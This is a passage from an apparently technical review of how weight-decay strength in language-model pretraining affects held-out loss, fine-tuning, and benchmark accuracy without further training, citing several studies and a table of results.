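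The crossover budgets also fit the rule. With 100 million unique tokens, λ = 3.0 makes updates fade in about 1.1 passes and eventually gives the lowest loss. With 400 million, the fading time is 0.27 passes, and λ = 3.0 never becomes the best choice. The agreement is only approximate, because the studies often tried values of λ a factor of two or more apart. The rule also concerns held-out loss, whereas the best λ for fine-tuning in the table from Han and colleagues implies a shorter fading time in four of the five groups.

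Min found that tuning λ mattered more with large batches and scarce text. Small batches produce noisier gradients, which Min suggests also limit overfitting. Smaller batches also mean that decay is applied more often per pass over the data, so a small batch with moderate λ can shrink the weights as much as a large batch with high λ. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing the batch from 512 to 64 sequences lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. In a later version of the recipe, applying decay to the token embeddings, which some training software leaves out, lowered the loss by a further 0.02.

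### Accuracy without further training

Lower held-out loss on scarce text and better fine-tuning are both well supported, at least for models of up to a few billion parameters. Neither is an OOD test. The nearest evidence on accuracy without further training comes from standard benchmarks, which are an uncertain guide to OOD performance. Han and colleagues report the average accuracy of their pretrained models on five of these before any fine-tuning:

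| Model | λ = 0.1 | Intermediate λ (0.3 or 0.5) | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| OLMo-2, 20 tokens per parameter | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| OLMo-2, 140 tokens per parameter | 61% | 60% | 56% |

Stronger decay made almost no difference to accuracy at 20 tokens per parameter and reduced it at 140. Among the models trained at 140, those that adapted better to new tasks were therefore less accurate before they adapted.

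Lovelace and colleagues trained models to check their crossover budgets, and these models can be compared at similar ID loss. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to 19 benchmarks, in bits per byte, where lower is better. At the first crossover, two models had the same size and number of passes. The one with λ = 1.0 had 2% lower perplexity on held-out web text, but the benchmark scores were almost identical, at 1.466 for λ = 1.0 and 1.462 for λ = 0.1.

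At the crossover for 500 million unique tokens, strong decay gave a better benchmark score (1.32 compared with 1.36) despite slightly higher perplexity on web text. However, an earlier run with the same λ = 0.1 settings scored 1.30, so this difference is within the variation between runs. Strong decay clearly improved benchmark scores only at larger budgets, where it also clearly lowered the ID loss.

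The most favourable result comes from Hang and colleagues' 180-million-parameter models, whose average benchmark score at the default initialisation rose by about three points when λ increased from 0.1 to 1. But Hang and colleagues did not match the models on ID loss, so the gain may come from better language modelling in general. None of these pretraining experiments held out a kind of text or a combination of skills and then tested the models on it. The evidence for strong decay on that kind of OOD test still comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks.
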